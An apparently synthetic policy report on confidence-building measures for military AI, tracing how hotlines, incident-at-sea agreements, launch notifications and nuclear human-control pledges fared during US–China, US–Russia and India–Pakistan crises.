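# Military AI confidence-building measures and how they fared when relations worsened

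## What confidence-building measures are and how to tell whether one survived

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step that a government takes to keep a rival from misreading its military behavior. The government might announce an exercise in advance, keep a telephone line open, publish its policy or accept rules for ships that meet at sea. It doesn't give up any weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War. Since 2019, governments and private experts have tried to apply it to military artificial intelligence through pledges about nuclear weapons, public statements of principle, United Nations talks, and meetings between American and Chinese officials and scholars. Relations among the big powers worsened sharply over the same years, so there is now a record of how such measures fare when the parties are barely speaking and need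 them most.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), on its reference page *Military confidence building measures*, says the short-term aim of these measures is to correct mistaken beliefs about another state's military motives. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation that produced such a mistake. The American players believed they were showing restraint, while the Chinese players thought the Americans were preparing to fight.

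### The difference from arms control

Arms control covers promises not to develop, build, field or use certain weapons, while confidence-building measures (CBMs) work through transparency, notification and monitoring. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make this distinction in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, was arms control. A party that cheats on such a treaty gains a military advantage, so the other side usually wants some way to verify compliance before it signs. A hotline carries no comparable risk, because if the rival stops answering, the caller loses a source of information but no military strength.

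The line between CBMs and arms control is not always clear, because some CBMs restrict what armies may do. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2024) sorts CBMs into measures of transparency, cooperation and constraint. The Vienna Document, a European agreement dating from 1990, provided for on-site inspections, and its 1999 version limited how often a state could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. It did not require states to give up any of their tanks.

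Governments can easily enter and leave these arrangements because so little is at stake. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that CBMs demand little trust at the outset and have no legal force, and that a government can revoke one to protest a rival's conduct. In the United States, they don't need approval from Congress either. Puscas gives a reason to expect CBMs to last longer than this implies. Voluntary practices acquire a political obligation, and states that abruptly dropped practices they had followed for decades have met stern reactions. If that is right, measures become harder to abandon as they age, and those on military AI are all still new.

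### The main types

Proposals for military AI borrow from five older kinds of measure.

- A declaration is a public statement of policy or principle. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted principles requiring its AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. When one government drafts such a statement and invites others to endorse it, the result is a political declaration, which any of them may later abandon without legal consequence.
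- A notification tells other states about an activity before it happens. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give notice of major military exercises.
- A hotline is a direct line between leaders or commanders. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- A code of conduct lays down how forces should behave when they meet, as the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 did for warships.
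- An exchange of information is a regular swap of data. Since 1991 governments have been able to report their arms imports and exports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

The Helsinki conference brought the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) into diplomatic language, and Dominioni (2026) notes that states have since extended the idea well beyond military matters. A CNAS (2024) report on rules for uncrewed vehicles favors new CBMs but acknowledges that successful ones have been rare.

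### Why military AI prompted new proposals

In 2020, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in the journal *Orbis* whether confidence-building measures had a role in military AI. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre listed possible measures, from meetings between scholars to an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They offered these as ideas to examine and did not endorse any particular one.

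One risk was speed. Chinese scholars had written of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning the point where combat moves too fast for people to follow. Commanders might then hand decisions to machines simply because they expected the enemy to do the same, and a minor accident could grow into a catastrophe before anyone stepped in.

Another concern was how to judge intent. Suppose an autonomous ship fires on a foreign patrol boat. The patrol boat's government has to work out whether someone in the rival capital ordered the shot, whether the software followed its rules in a situation nobody had foreseen, or whether it malfunctioned. Horowitz and Scharre admit that human crews raise the same question, but a crew can understand an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", and the kind of machine they had in mind could not. Commanders also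 cannot recall a system after losing contact with it, even if a ceasefire has been agreed. Older rules may not cover uncrewed craft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* recounts how a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone, acts that would have broken the two countries' naval incidents agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

The last worry was poor testing. A military that believes its rival is about to field a new system has a reason to cut its own trials short, and its rival has the same reason. Horowitz and Scharre call the outcome a "race to the bottom" on safety. Testing is hardest for the rarest events, such as nuclear attacks, because there are few real examples on which to train a warning system.

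These dangers may be smaller than they look. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, objects that many of the frightening scenarios require armed forces to act against their own interests, since militaries want equipment that works and leaders dislike limiting their own options over escalation. The article sees the real danger in states that doubt their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and hit back, because those states have the strongest motive to automate. It still recommends CBMs, which is consistent with its objection because the argument for them requires only a shared wish to avoid a war that neither side chose, however likely that war is.

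*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries adopt AI slowly and that their pace of adoption is what matters for agreements. This is its response to a different doubt, that the technology changes too fast for any agreement to keep up.

By the autumn of 2026 the idea had moved from think-tank papers to summit documents. In September Washington announced that it and Beijing would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's new term for AI in general, and set up an incident channel through which one government can warn or question the other about a dangerous event involving AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that both should be judged as confidence-building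 measures. Neither would restrain innovation or shift the balance of AI power, and neither comes with enforcement or verification. On this view, the dialogue should be judged by whether it makes each side less opaque to the other, and continues to do so once they quarrel, rather than by whether it slows the race.

### Who talks, about what, and under which rules

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of a China–US dialogue on nuclear weapons that two American research institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Track 2 involves only private experts. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 talks, though governments had to take over before there was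 an agreement to sign.

Unofficial talks, known as Track 2 dialogues, can continue when official ones stop. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) counts this among their chief strengths and adds that they work best when participants report what they learn to officials. Participants cannot commit a government to anything, which makes the talks easier to hold but limits what they can achieve. A Track 2 dialogue that survives a crisis is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than an official channel that does.

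Much of the effort on AI concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. The launch order is the last step in a long process. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an American attack that was not happening, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Human control is the principle that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision. It can apply to the launch order alone or also to earlier judgments like Petrov's, and states differ on what it requires. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch does not settle how far the person giving the order may rely on software for the warning.

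Multilateral talks can also fail because, under a consensus rule, any one participating state can block a decision. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though, according to Perry World House, its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Delegates under such a rule can meet for years without deciding anything, so a forum's continued meetings are weak evidence that a confidence-building measure has survived.

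### The downturns

In this report, a diplomatic downturn is a period with specific dates in which rivals cut contacts, imposed penalties or came close to conflict. Four such periods are relevant to the military AI measures.

- February 2022: Russia invaded Ukraine. The war became one of the main obstacles to prolonging New START.
- August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On August 5 Beijing canceled talks between theater commanders, defense policy talks and meetings on maritime safety, the first three items in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).
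- February 2023: a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put off a trip to Beijing hours before departure, as DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023) reported, and an American warplane shot the balloon down the next day.
- 2025: the United States and China fought over trade. In April each raised tariffs on the other's goods above 100 percent, and in October China widened its export controls on rare earths and President Trump threatened further tariffs in reply.

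The change of administration in Washington on January 20, 2025 should be counted separately from downturns in relations, so that it is clear which of the two damaged a measure. Two governments that fall out may still want the measure back later. A change of government can leave relations with the rival unchanged, but the people who negotiated the measure leave, and their successors may see it as the other party's project. A measure could therefore survive every quarrel with Beijing and then lapse because nobody in the new administration cared to keep it up.

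### The test of survival

A measure can survive at three levels. It survives on paper if the parties still affirm the text, in meetings if they still meet to carry it out, and in use if someone relies on it during a crisis and it works as agreed. At each level, a measure persisted if it kept going through the downturn, lapsed if it stopped without replacement, or was revived if it stopped and later restarted.

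A confidence-building measure can survive at one level and fail at another, as an invented case shows. Two rivals agree to warn each other whenever an armed drone loses contact with its controllers, and each names a duty office and a telephone number. Two years later they fall out over an island, and one of them stops sending anyone to the annual review. Both foreign ministries still tell journalists that the agreement is in force. One night a drone from the first country drifts toward the coast of the second. The first country's duty officer calls the second's, who has orders to discuss nothing without permission from the capital. Permission does not arrive until morning, and by then the second country has shot down the drone and put its bombers on alert. The agreement still existed on paper, but its meetings had lapsed and it failed in use the one time it was needed.

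Something close to this happened on February 4, 2023, when the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the balloon was shot down. China declined even though the means of talking existed, according to the Pentagon spokesman quoted in Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). War on the Rocks suggests that Chinese officials seem to treat crisis links as a reward for less hostile American behavior, and try to deter US operations near China by deliberately raising the sense of risk. If so, the refusal was a matter of policy that no technical fix would have changed.

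By contrast, Russia kept sending the United States information about missile launches through a Cold War data exchange after February 2022, while its army was fighting in Ukraine, as Shoker and colleagues report, so the exchange survived in use. The dialogues that Beijing canceled in August 2022 fall in between. Beijing called off meetings under a 1998 maritime safety agreement without renouncing it, so the agreement survived on paper. The wider military dialogue stopped and was revived after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military talks when they met in November 2023.

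Survival is also different from success. Horowitz and Scharre cite the border agreements between India and China, which did not prevent deadly clashes in the Himalayas in 2020. Even during the fighting, both sides generally avoided firearms, in keeping with the agreements, and this probably kept the death toll down.

The third level, survival in use, is the hardest to judge. Governments seldom publish records of their crisis calls, and a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch doesn't even involve a call that could be answered or ignored. Some measures have never faced a crisis of the kind they address, so their survival in use is unknown, even if both governments still affirm the text.

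## Military hotlines and incident agreements before AI

Older hotlines and incident agreements have been through the kind of crisis that most AI measures have yet to face, some of them several times. Lonergan draws on the Cold War to consider what American and Chinese talks about AI could achieve, but warns that both the rivalry and the technology are different now. Closer precedents include the military safety channel that the United States and China have had since 1998, and two measures that India and Pakistan have kept going through open fighting.

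### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed one another on the high seas for much of the 1960s. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the resulting agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

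The agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and gave the two navies a way to complain when someone broke them. According to FAS, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Each side reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. In a 1973 protocol, each side also promised not to make mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

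Naval officers ran the reviews. The naval historian David Winkler recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the Soviet delegation arrived in Washington for the first one, in May 1973, without its luggage, which had missed a connection in New York. Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who headed the American team, falsely told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. Winkler writes that incidents fell substantially over the agreement's first decade, though he gives no annual figures. The agreement probably contributed to the decline, but the early 1970s were also the years of détente, when both governments had other reasons to avoid incidents.

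The first serious downturn in relations came when Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in December 1979. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how close the Pentagon came to postponing the next review, due in Moscow on May 12, 1980. The US Navy also had its own grievance. The USS *Harlan County* had gone to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises, and the Americans alleged six violations of the agreement between April 11 and 18, followed by two more incidents that month. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the meeting, while civilian officials considered moving it to neutral ground in Vienna.

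A legal adviser, M.J. Cifrino, talked the Pentagon out of postponing the annual review. Cifrino argued that a postponement might let Moscow claim that the Americans had breached the accord and would have to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, so a run of violations was a reason to hold it. The American delegation went to Moscow and showed its government's displeasure by declining the lavish outings outside the capital. The Soviet hosts were annoyed and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

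The outings for visiting Soviet officers became more modest, but the talks stayed cordial. The officers toured New York and Newport in 1979, then visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs in 1981. The talks were still cordial in 1983, when Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the reviews. The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

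On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard, and the Soviet Navy then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure set out in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and said that they did. Another American officer found the Soviets very conciliatory at the 1984 review. The agreement therefore stayed in use during one of the worst moments of the late Cold War. This account relies on the memories of American participants, who had reason to be proud of the agreement, but they described a specific demand and a specific change in how Soviet ships behaved.

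In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer who was observing Soviet forces there under a 1947 agreement. Winkler's two articles end before the shooting, so they do not cover its effect on that year's naval review. The two armies kept up the observation arrangement until German reunification in 1990.

The annual naval reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. DefenseMirror's *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions* reported that American and Russian delegations met in Washington in July 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and then resumed. Winkler, writing three months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thought the war could justify withdrawing from the agreement. He added that its negotiators had such a period in mind, when one captain's mistake might look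 like an act of war.

### American and Chinese military channels

The American and Chinese defense ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. It commits the two militaries to regular talks about safety at sea and in the air but, unlike the US–Soviet agreement, sets no detailed rules for what ships and pilots should do when they meet. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), which runs American forces in the region, nonetheless calls the MMCA working group its main means of discussing operational safety directly with the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

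On April 1, 2001, a little over three years after the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), a Chinese fighter struck an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Diplomats ended the standoff with a carefully worded American letter, and the MMCA played no visible part. That September, officers from both sides met in Guam under the agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision.

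Soviet admirals had complained when the Americans cut the sightseeing from the talks. Beijing used the talks themselves as leverage, which their designers had not intended. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) records that the PLA had repeatedly suspended exchanges, most recently in October 2008, to press Washington to stop selling arms to Taiwan, lift legal limits on military contacts and drop the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power.

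Washington also wanted a telephone line. According to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, the United States and China agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008 after years of talks, which sped up once President George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call that April. DVIDS's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) reported that he spent part of it congratulating the Chinese defense minister on a recent promotion. In 2014 the two defense ministries signed two memoranda on voluntary confidence-building measures, one of them on notifying each other of major military activities. In 2015 they negotiated an annex on using the telephone link in a crisis. The text, published by the USC US-China Institute, commits both sides in principle to "sustained channels of communication".

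All of these arrangements were in place when Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan in August 2022. China responded by cancelling the next session of the maritime working group, which had last met by video in December 2021, along with the other defense talks. Beijing's published list of cancellations did not include the telephone link, so an outsider reading it in January 2023 would have counted the link as still available. The link did remain connected, but China refused Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon in February 2023.

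US–China military talks began to resume with the Biden–Xi meeting of November 15, 2023. The maritime group met in Honolulu on April 3 and 4, 2024, almost 28 months after its previous session. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military to military talks with China* (2024) described it as the third military channel to reopen since the summit. The meeting followed Pentagon accusations the previous fall that Chinese pilots had made large numbers of risky approaches to American and allied surveillance planes (The Washington Times, 2024).

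Since then the meetings have stayed fairly close to schedule. The working group, made up of officers responsible for safety at sea, met in Qingdao in early November 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). But within two weeks China's defense minister refused to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.

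The channel outlived the American administration that restored it. The group's April 2025 session was the first working-level military meeting of Donald Trump's second term, according to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*, and the group met again in Hawaii in November. Two sessions in a year of tariff war are less impressive given their timing, because neither side had to send officers to a meeting at the height of the dispute. The spring session took place on April 2 and 3, just as the tariff fight was breaking out, and the autumn one came almost three weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed a truce in South Korea.

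U.S.-China military contacts expanded after the truce. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the Chinese defense minister, Admiral Dong Jun, in Malaysia. According to The Watch, a military journal, Hegseth said they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels" to defuse problems. Officials held the 19th round of defense policy talks in Washington in December 2025, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The maritime group met again in Honolulu in May 2026, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) announced.

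That summer Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, spoke at a Chinese embassy reception for the PLA's 99th anniversary. In the speech, published as *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, he credited Hegseth with repairing a "once-broken" channel and said Washington wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". The maritime talks had in fact resumed nine months before Hegseth took office. Still, a new administration has less reason to drop a measure it claims as its own work.

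In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite the maritime agreement as a precedent for AI. They say it shows that the two governments can sustain a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see value in it. The years since 2024 fit that description, but the 28-month gap doesn't. Beijing canceled the meetings in August 2022 even though they were just as regular and their subject just as narrow. The agreement is evidence that the dialogue can be revived after a break, but not that these conditions will sustain it.

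The newest addition, a US-China memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, is still unfinished. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The same summit produced the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's one-page statement on the visit gave few details. It quoted Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, who saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

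U.S. and Chinese officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate at a meeting of the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The American account calls the group annual. A Chinese defense ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), called the session the fourth. If the ministry is counting from the group's first meeting in October 2020, the group did not meet in several of the years since.

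In mid-November the memorandum was still under negotiation. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks and that negotiators hoped for a deal before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The leaders met there on November 19, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December 2026. It is a bad sign that a text on crisis calls has stalled during the friendliest months in years. It is also not obvious what the text would add, since the two militaries already had an agreed procedure for crisis calls when China turned one down in February 2023.

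### American and Russian measures after Crimea

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the first US–Russian measures for cyber incidents in June 2013. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical warnings. Officials could send urgent questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that have passed arms control messages between Washington and Moscow since the late 1980s. A direct telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council, and a working group would meet regularly to discuss threats. These measures are probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, since they also concerned software, fast-moving events and uncertainty about who was responsible.

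The working group was less than a year old when Russia annexed Crimea. Washington responded by suspending the presidential commission that oversaw the group, and the meetings lapsed. The message link stayed open. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, the first time either side was known to have used the link for a serious cyber complaint. Moscow received the message but denied responsibility, so the dispute remained unsettled. A channel for asking whether something was an accident can do little about a deliberate operation. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin started new expert talks on cyber threats in June 2021, but the talks stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

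New START was a much stronger agreement than the cyber measures. It was a ratified treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. It broke down in stages, starting in March 2020, when inspections stopped because of the pandemic. They never resumed. In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation while promising to respect the warhead limits, and Washington responded by withholding data of its own. The treaty remained formally in force for three more years, without inspections or meetings, until it expired in February 2026. Perry World House notes that it had no successor.

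A much smaller agreement from 1988 fared better. It commits Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. In March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister seemed to say that all missile notifications had ended along with participation in New START, but the foreign ministry soon clarified that the 1988 notices would continue.

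In November 2024, Russia went further than the 1988 agreement required. It warned Washington through the risk reduction centers before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, even though the agreement doesn't cover missiles of that range. The warning came about half an hour before the launch, according to the Kremlin. It did nothing to protect the people of Dnipro, but it reduced the chance that American officers tracking the launch would have to guess where the missile was going and whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

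Ordinary telephone calls between the two defense ministries also continued. In March 2023 an American drone crashed into the Black Sea after a Russian fighter struck its propeller. The Russian defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, spoke with Austin the next day. Five weeks earlier, the Chinese defense minister had refused to talk with Austin about a balloon. Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming, so the general state of relations cannot explain why Russia agreed to talk and China did not.

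### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities on December 31, 1988. They have exchanged lists of the facilities it covers every January 1 since 1992, including in the years of the Kargil war in 1999, the border mobilization of 2001 and 2002, and the air strikes of 2019. The exchange requires no meeting and no goodwill beyond handing over a document.

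A second measure is the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, the officers in charge of each army's day-to-day operations. The armies have had it since the 1970s and use it for routine contact as well as emergencies. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Designers of AI incident channels worry about this kind of emergency. The hotline was working, but India did not use it in time to tell Pakistan that the launch was a mistake. Pakistan complained that it had not been warned promptly, and India explained the accident publicly only two days after the launch.

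The hardest test of both measures came in 2025. On April 22 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two governments expelled each other's military attachés, closed their main border crossing and put older agreements in doubt. India suspended its participation in the 1960 treaty dividing the waters of the Indus. On May 7 it launched strikes on Pakistan, and within days the exchange grew to include Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House calls the fighting a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

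The hotline failed at first. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said afterward that India had tried to explain its opening strikes to Pakistan but had been rebuffed. On the afternoon of May 10, Ghai's Pakistani counterpart called, and the two agreed to stop firing at five o'clock Indian time. They spoke again on May 12 to keep the truce in place. The hotline's share of the credit is disputed. Trump announced the ceasefire first and said the United States had brokered it, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. Both accounts can be partly true, because American pressure may have produced the decision to stop, and the armies still needed a way to agree on a time.

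The agreement on nuclear sites is harder to judge because both governments keep the lists secret, so outsiders can't check whether any listed site was attacked. Rumors spread that Indian missiles had hit a Pakistani nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, which India denied. The two countries exchanged lists as usual on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after the fighting.

### Survival on paper, in meetings and in use

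The table sets out the outcomes by level.

| Measure | Main shocks | On paper | In meetings | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Afghanistan, 1979; airliner, 1983 | Persisted | Persisted, with less hospitality | Persisted: Soviet ships stopped their harassment after a protest |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Collision, 2001; Pelosi visit, 2022 | Persisted | Revived in 2024 | No visible part in the 2001 crisis |
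| Defense Telephone Link | Balloon, 2023 | Persisted | None required | Failed: China declined the call |
| 2013 cyber measures | Crimea, 2014 | Not publicly renounced | Working group lapsed | American warning delivered in 2016 |
| New START | Ukraine war, 2022 | Lapsed in 2026 | Lapsed | Inspections lapsed |
| 1988 launch notifications | Ukraine war, 2022 | Persisted | None required | Persisted |
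| India–Pakistan nuclear lists | Fighting, May 2025 | Persisted | None required; yearly exchange persisted | Compliance unverifiable from outside |
| India–Pakistan military hotline | Fighting, May 2025 | Persisted | Routine contact continued | Rebuffed on May 7, then used to arrange the ceasefire |

The column on formal survival is the least informative, because states rarely renounced these agreements. Only New START ended, and it expired on a date set in the treaty.

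Whether governments kept meeting about a channel was also a poorer guide to its use than one would expect. The 2013 cyber link carried a warning two years after its working group had stopped meeting. The United States and China had held talks about crisis communication for years, but a call in February 2023 went unanswered. A government can therefore learn only a little about whether an AI incident channel will work from whether talks about it continue. It would learn more from small, unwelcome uses of the channel, such as a complaint about a drone or a question about a strange test, and from how long the other side takes to reply.

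## Pledges by the nuclear powers to keep humans in charge of launch decisions

Unlike a hotline, a government's promise about its own nuclear weapons doesn't require another country's cooperation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. In July 2022, the three Western powers promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They repeated the promise in 2025, after changes of government in the United States and Britain. In the same speech, they explained why they had just voted against a UN resolution demanding human control.

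### The 2022 pledge

France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They submitted the working paper three days before the NPT review conference opened. They described the commitment as long-standing policy, so they were not announcing a change in practice. The pledge does not mention artificial intelligence and would apply equally to older kinds of automation.

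The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order to judgments about warnings, like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. But the three governments did not list the actions they considered critical or explain how much a person has to do to count as involved.

In early warning systems, software can sort the signals from satellites and radars and select which ones an officer sees. If the officer must confirm an alarm before it goes any further, a government can say that it has kept its pledge. But the officer may have only two or three minutes and no independent information to check against the program's near-certain assessment, so whether the officer is in control is open to argument.

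Advice on targets raises a similar problem. A president who picks one of four strike options has made the decision, even if a program drew up the options, estimated the deaths from each and ranked one first. The pledge does not rule this out as long as people check the program's work at whatever points the government considers critical.

Automated retaliation is the hardest case, because a leader can make a decision long before anyone carries it out. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and a human crew would carry out those orders. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union automated part of the process with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could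 still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, a small crew in a bunker gained the authority to send launch orders. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

A system that launched without a crew would break the 2022 pledge, in which the three governments promised human involvement in both making and executing launch decisions. A system like Perimeter might comply, since its defenders could point to the leader who switched it on and the crew who sent the order. But it would have automated the most important judgment, that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were dead.

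The three governments offered their principles as ideas that the whole review conference could endorse, but it never did, and the pledge remained a statement by three allies. The 2022 conference broke down because Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

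### Russia and the forum of the five

On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The three Western powers published their principles that July and presented them as a way of carrying out the leaders' declaration. In the same opening paragraph, they accused Russia of an unlawful war and "reckless nuclear actions". Russia could hardly have signed that document, though it could still have issued its own pledge.

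The United States asked again in 2024. At a press briefing on May 2, State Department official Paul Dean said it would welcome a matching statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That November, China joined the United States in a narrower affirmation that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly noted affirmations from China, the United States, France and Britain, but listed none from Russia.

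Russia's stated objection has been about where to discuss the subject. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Russia told the General Assembly in 2025 that a debate there was premature until the nuclear powers had discussed the matter among themselves. Russia did not argue that machines should be free to launch, but it did not commit itself to anything either. It may be avoiding a detailed promise because it does not want to explain how Perimeter works, but this is a guess, and Moscow has not given it as a reason.

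The five have a forum for the discussion Russia wants. Their officials have met as a group since at least September 2009, when they held a conference in London, in talks that diplomats call the P5 process. The talks continued after Russia invaded Ukraine. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' document collection *P5 Conferences* (2026) includes a Russian press release on a working-level meeting in Riyadh on February 29, 2024, two years into the war. Russia chaired the meeting, and officials from three governments that were arming Ukraine attended. China was due to take over the chairmanship soon afterward.

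The forum therefore kept meeting, though at a lower level than the leaders' statement of 2022 had suggested. Its achievements are much less clear. In May 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* called the process "ongoing but underperforming". The best evidence on AI is Russia's argument that a wider debate was premature because the five still needed to discuss the subject, which implies that they had not reached a common position on AI in nuclear command by the autumn of 2025. Russia also chaired the forum in 2023 and 2024, after the three-power pledge, so it was as well placed as any of the five to raise the subject.

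### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico took the question to a forum where the nuclear powers are a small minority and have no veto. It began consultations in July 2025 and submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, joined as sponsors.

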